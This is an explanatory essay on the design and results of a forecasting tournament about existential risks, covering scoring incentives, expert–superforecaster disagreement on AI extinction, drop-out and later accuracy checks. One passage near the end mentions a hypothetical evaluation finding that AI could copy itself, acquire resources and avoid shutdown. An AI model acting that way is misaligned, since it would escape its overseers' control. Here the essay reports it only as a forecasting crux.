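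How much this matters depends on whether the thought people put into the paid questions also informed their unpaid answers. The control group in the 2021 experiment did worse without a reward for accuracy, but its members had no other reason to study the questions. Ruth has to think hard about AI extinction to predict what two well-informed groups will say about it, and her teammates will read her explanation, so she seems unlikely to state her own belief carelessly. Still, the organisers gave everyone both questions, so they could not test whether paying people for their own beliefs would have changed those answers.

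The payments also leave a small loophole. Ruth is paid to predict the superforecasters' median, and her own stated belief counts towards it. Since she isn't paid for that belief, she would move it towards her prediction if she cared only about her payment, hoping to shift the median the same way. With 88 superforecasters answering the AI question, one person can hardly shift the median, so this is unlikely to have affected the results. Persuading a whole team would shift it more, and the organisers also rewarded persuasion.

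### Rewarding persuasion

The formula in the 2022 plan rewards a rationale according to how much it reduces a reader's squared error, from (p − y)² before reading to (p + Δ − y)² afterwards.

The formula gives authors a good reason to be honest. Suppose an author believes the event has probability q. The expected value of (p − y)² is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second part is the same before and after reading, so it cancels, and the author's expected reward is

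(p − q)² − (p + Δ − q)²

This is largest when the reader ends up at exactly q. An author who believes the probability is 1% gains by moving a reader from 3% to 1%, but would lose some of that gain by pushing the reader on to 0.1%. Exaggerating to try to influence policy would also cost the author money.

The formula works less well for rare events. If an author moves a reader from 3% to 0.4% and the event doesn't happen, the reward is 0.0009. Moving a reader from 50% to 40% on an everyday question that resolves "no" earns 0.09, about a hundred times as much, so authors who wanted the money would write about the everyday question. The plan also allowed for a version based on log scores, which reduces the ratio to about seven.

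The XPT cannot have used either version to award prizes on the 2100 questions, because the outcome, y, is still unknown. For questions about 2024 or 2030, the organisers would have had to wait for the outcome. Hadshar says only that the tournament gave prizes for good rationales. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others' forecasts accurately.

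The accuracy requirement looks like a substitute for the missing y. It would exclude someone who persuaded teammates but had little idea what forecasters in general believed, but not someone who was persuasive, good at predicting what others believed, and wrong about the risk. The plan was meant to reward "educators, not demagogues", but no one can yet tell them apart on a question about 2100.

### Prizes for the best forecasters

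Forecasters maximize their expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting their true beliefs, but those who want to come first may do better by exaggerating.

Suppose ten unrelated questions each have an 80% chance of "yes". On the Brier scale, where lower is better, an honest forecaster who answers 80% every time can expect a total of 3.2, while a gambler who answers 100% every time can expect a worse total of 4.0. But the gambler has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten right and scoring a perfect zero. The honest forecaster cannot score better than 0.8, even if every answer is "yes". If the organiser pays only the top five out of 169 people, the gamble is very attractive. Log scoring does not remove the incentive to gamble, because someone who misses the prize loses nothing more by scoring minus infinity.

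The 2021 experiment had this weakness because it paid its $100 prizes to the top five. For the XPT, Karger described accuracy bonuses based on a proper scoring rule, and noted that such rules reward accuracy only "under some conditions". One condition is that the payment rises in proportion to the score, so that gambling lowers a forecaster's expected pay.

The XPT protected the long-run questions more reliably by not paying for beliefs about them, so nobody could win a prize by exaggerating those beliefs. The institute also reports medians, which a few forecasters gambling on extreme answers can hardly change.

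The extinction questions for 2030 are more exposed to distortion by the payments. If the 2030 bonuses cover them, a forecaster who cares only about money again does best by answering zero. The superforecasters' median for AI was one in a million, so at least half of them answered above zero. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because an answer that small has almost no effect on the Brier score compared with answering zero.

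## What later evidence shows about the design (2023 to 2026)

The organisers had expected months of argument to bring the experts and the superforecasters closer together. According to Morris, who set out the institute's next steps in September 2023, this mostly did not happen. On the questions where participants disagreed most at the start, they disagreed nearly as much at the end.

Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when everyone worked alone, and from the last stage.

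| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell by only a third. A government that multiplies the chance of extinction by the harm it would cause would still calculate an expected harm eight times larger from the experts' forecasts than from the superforecasters'. Karger himself thought there had not been much convergence. The change is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if the forecasts are independent, but the participants had spent months reading their teammates' forecasts.

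It is also unclear how much of the change came from persuasion. Both medians fell, which moved the superforecasters slightly away from the experts' view, so all the narrowing came from the experts. Karger suggested that the superforecasters may have convinced the experts, or that growing attention to AI safety in the news may have reassured them.

The groups were closer on catastrophe than on extinction. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 9%. For one caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2%. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.5%, against 0.07% for superforecasters. The two groups agreed on extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes, where forecasters have a historical record to start from. But people who gave a high estimate for one man-made risk tended to give high estimates for the others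 too. Karger thought this might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, and a few weeks of comments about AI seem unlikely to change such a belief.

### Drop-out and weak debates

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, leaving roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the original 32 remained in the last stage.

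Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He was less worried about the final estimates, because the people who stayed had barely moved and he thought those who left would not have moved much either. His view of those who left is a guess, since they never made the later forecasts that would settle it. The final medians also seem to include some of them, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI question but only about 72 finished the tournament. If the organisers carried forward the last forecasts of people who left early, those people count as having heard the other side's arguments and not changed their minds, when they may never have heard those arguments.

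Several participants later gave explanations online. One said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months, and the organisers had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post on the forum. This person thought bias on both sides mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another doubted that anyone could resolve such complex disagreements in comment threads, and had wanted to set up calls. A third lost motivation because the tournament demanded so much effort. A fourth found it tedious at times, but kept going because of a sense of commitment, a belief that the world needs more forecasting, and the money.

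Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In some, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither got any further. In better exchanges, someone pointed out a fact a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised their forecast. To encourage good debate, the organisers had teammates vote for the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners. They did not require calls or guide the arguments, and Karger later thought more structure would have helped.

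### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more focused exchange between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. If tiredness and weak debate were the main obstacles to agreement, this should have brought the two groups closer. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

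For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Karger estimated that the XPT took about 50 hours per person, so the typical concerned participant worked fewer hours than that, but spent all of them on one subject.

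The concerned group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition included a permanent collapse of civilisation, so these figures are not comparable with the XPT's extinction forecasts. The ratio between the groups fell from 250 to about 167, again by a third. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from policy-makers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

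Participants could summarise the other side's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the result very well. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

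This is fairly good evidence that a more active forum would not have closed the XPT's gap. It is not conclusive, because the institute chose these 22 people for their disagreement, and people with extreme views may be unusually hard to persuade.

The follow-up also did not test the effect of the XPT's limited anonymity. In the Delphi method, group members give their judgments anonymously so that they can change their minds without embarrassment. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues concede that this "may have been a mistake" and suggest anonymous judgments in all four stages next time. The passage appears in *Deep Analysis*, which compares the article with the 2023 working paper. The AI model Claude wrote the comparison for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. In the follow-up, participants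 argued on video calls as members of a "concerned" or "sceptical" group, which may have made it even harder for them to change their minds.

### Who predicted other people best

Participants who better predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Since reciprocal scoring is supposed to identify good judgment when no outcome is available, these findings seem to favour the lower estimates.

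But the same pattern could arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose all participants assume everyone agrees with them, and submit their own belief as their prediction for both the superforecasters and the AI experts. Each participant's score is the sum of the squared distances between their predictions and the two groups' final medians, 0.38% and 3%, so lower is better.

| Participant's own belief | Total squared error |
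|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 142 |
| 25% | 1,090 |

All four participants used the same lazy method, but the two who were most worried did far worse. A forecast can be at most 0.38 points below a median of 0.38%, but it can be dozens of points above it.

Familiarity may have added to the effect. Superforecasters made up 53% of the participants at the start and about 65% of those who finished, and everyone had to predict two medians, one of which was the superforecasters' median. A good score therefore shows knowledge of what this particular crowd thought, but it is unclear how much more it shows.

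The persistent gap is a more basic problem for reciprocal scoring, because the method relies on a common prior, the expectation that equally careful people will agree. The worried participants who lost points by overestimating everyone else's forecasts may have been acting on that expectation. By the final stage, nobody could reasonably expect the two groups to agree. An organiser who paid people only for matching the superforecasters would get answers near 0.38% from everyone, whatever they believed, while paying only for matching the AI experts would produce answers near 3%.

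Defenders of the method could say that the assumption covers only people who have done the same work, and that a few months of reading do not equal a career in AI. The assumption may still hold within each group. If so, reciprocal scoring can help show what each group thinks, but the organiser needs some other reason to trust one group over another.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by the outcome. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but also a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous later. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, it is very hard to distinguish a flat line from an exponential curve near its start.

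### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute scored the forecasts against the outcomes and compared the groups with each other, with educated members of the public, and with two simple rules.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields scored almost the same. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. The public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

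This overall tie conceals some large differences between subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
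| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results are hardly independent, because language models improving faster than expected contributed to all of them.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. On these questions, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'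 on AI but less accurate on climate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. These results support the institute's choice to report medians, at least for questions a few years ahead.

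The Olympiad question also shows that a participant can forecast an event relatively well and still score poorly on intersubjective accuracy. Suppose a participant in 2022 had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 60% and expected other careful people to agree. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised her for missing the superforecasters' 2.3%, though her own forecast was much closer to the truth than theirs.

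The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected a muddled result. When his team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups had made very similar short-run forecasts, so these questions had little chance of favouring either side. The result does not show that forecasting skill is useless for questions about 2100.

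The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Outside evaluation and changes of method

In 2024, The Unjournal published two evaluations of the 2023 working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis* lists mostly statistical criticisms: the confidence intervals did not properly capture uncertainty, the paper lacked formal statistical inference and estimates of dependence, and its methods of combining forecasts were unsuitable. The other criticisms concern the framing of the questions, the definition of an expert, a lack of training, possible bias from drop-out, and whether seeing earlier forecasts anchored participants.

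The organisers calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the forecasts they had and recording how much the median varied. A narrow interval shows that similar forecasters would probably have produced a similar median, but not that the true risk is close to it. The method also treats teammates' forecasts as independent unless it resamples whole teams. For example, if each team had ten people and the correlation between teammates' forecasts were 0.3 (both figures are invented), the variance of an average forecast would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as if the forecasts were independent. An interval that accounted for this correlation would be nearly twice as wide.

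The authors did not respond to The Unjournal in writing. In their journal article, they added a replication package and the discussion of the Delphi method, but they kept the medians and bootstrapped intervals and wrote less about drop-out than in the working paper. The journal's own reviewers may have prompted the additions.

The institute has put much of its later effort into finding better questions. In the 2023 follow-up, it measured how much each crux would change a person's forecast. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources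 and avoid shutdown. Even this crux would be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) then used structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 new questions.

The institute remained interested in intersubjective scoring but proposed a new use for it. Morris describes "Risk Mitigation tournaments", in which two skilled teams would each predict how the other ranks a set of policies. The same plan includes debates in which people must show they understand an argument before answering it, and tests of whether forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart.

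For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute dropped the long group debate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was surveying 100 experts, perhaps with a second survey later, because few people had changed their minds in the XPT and many experts had dropped out. A survey should lose fewer participants, but it also removes whatever effect discussion has. That effect may have been substantial for the AI experts in the XPT. A survey at the first stage would have found that they put the chance of extinction at 6%, twice their final figure.
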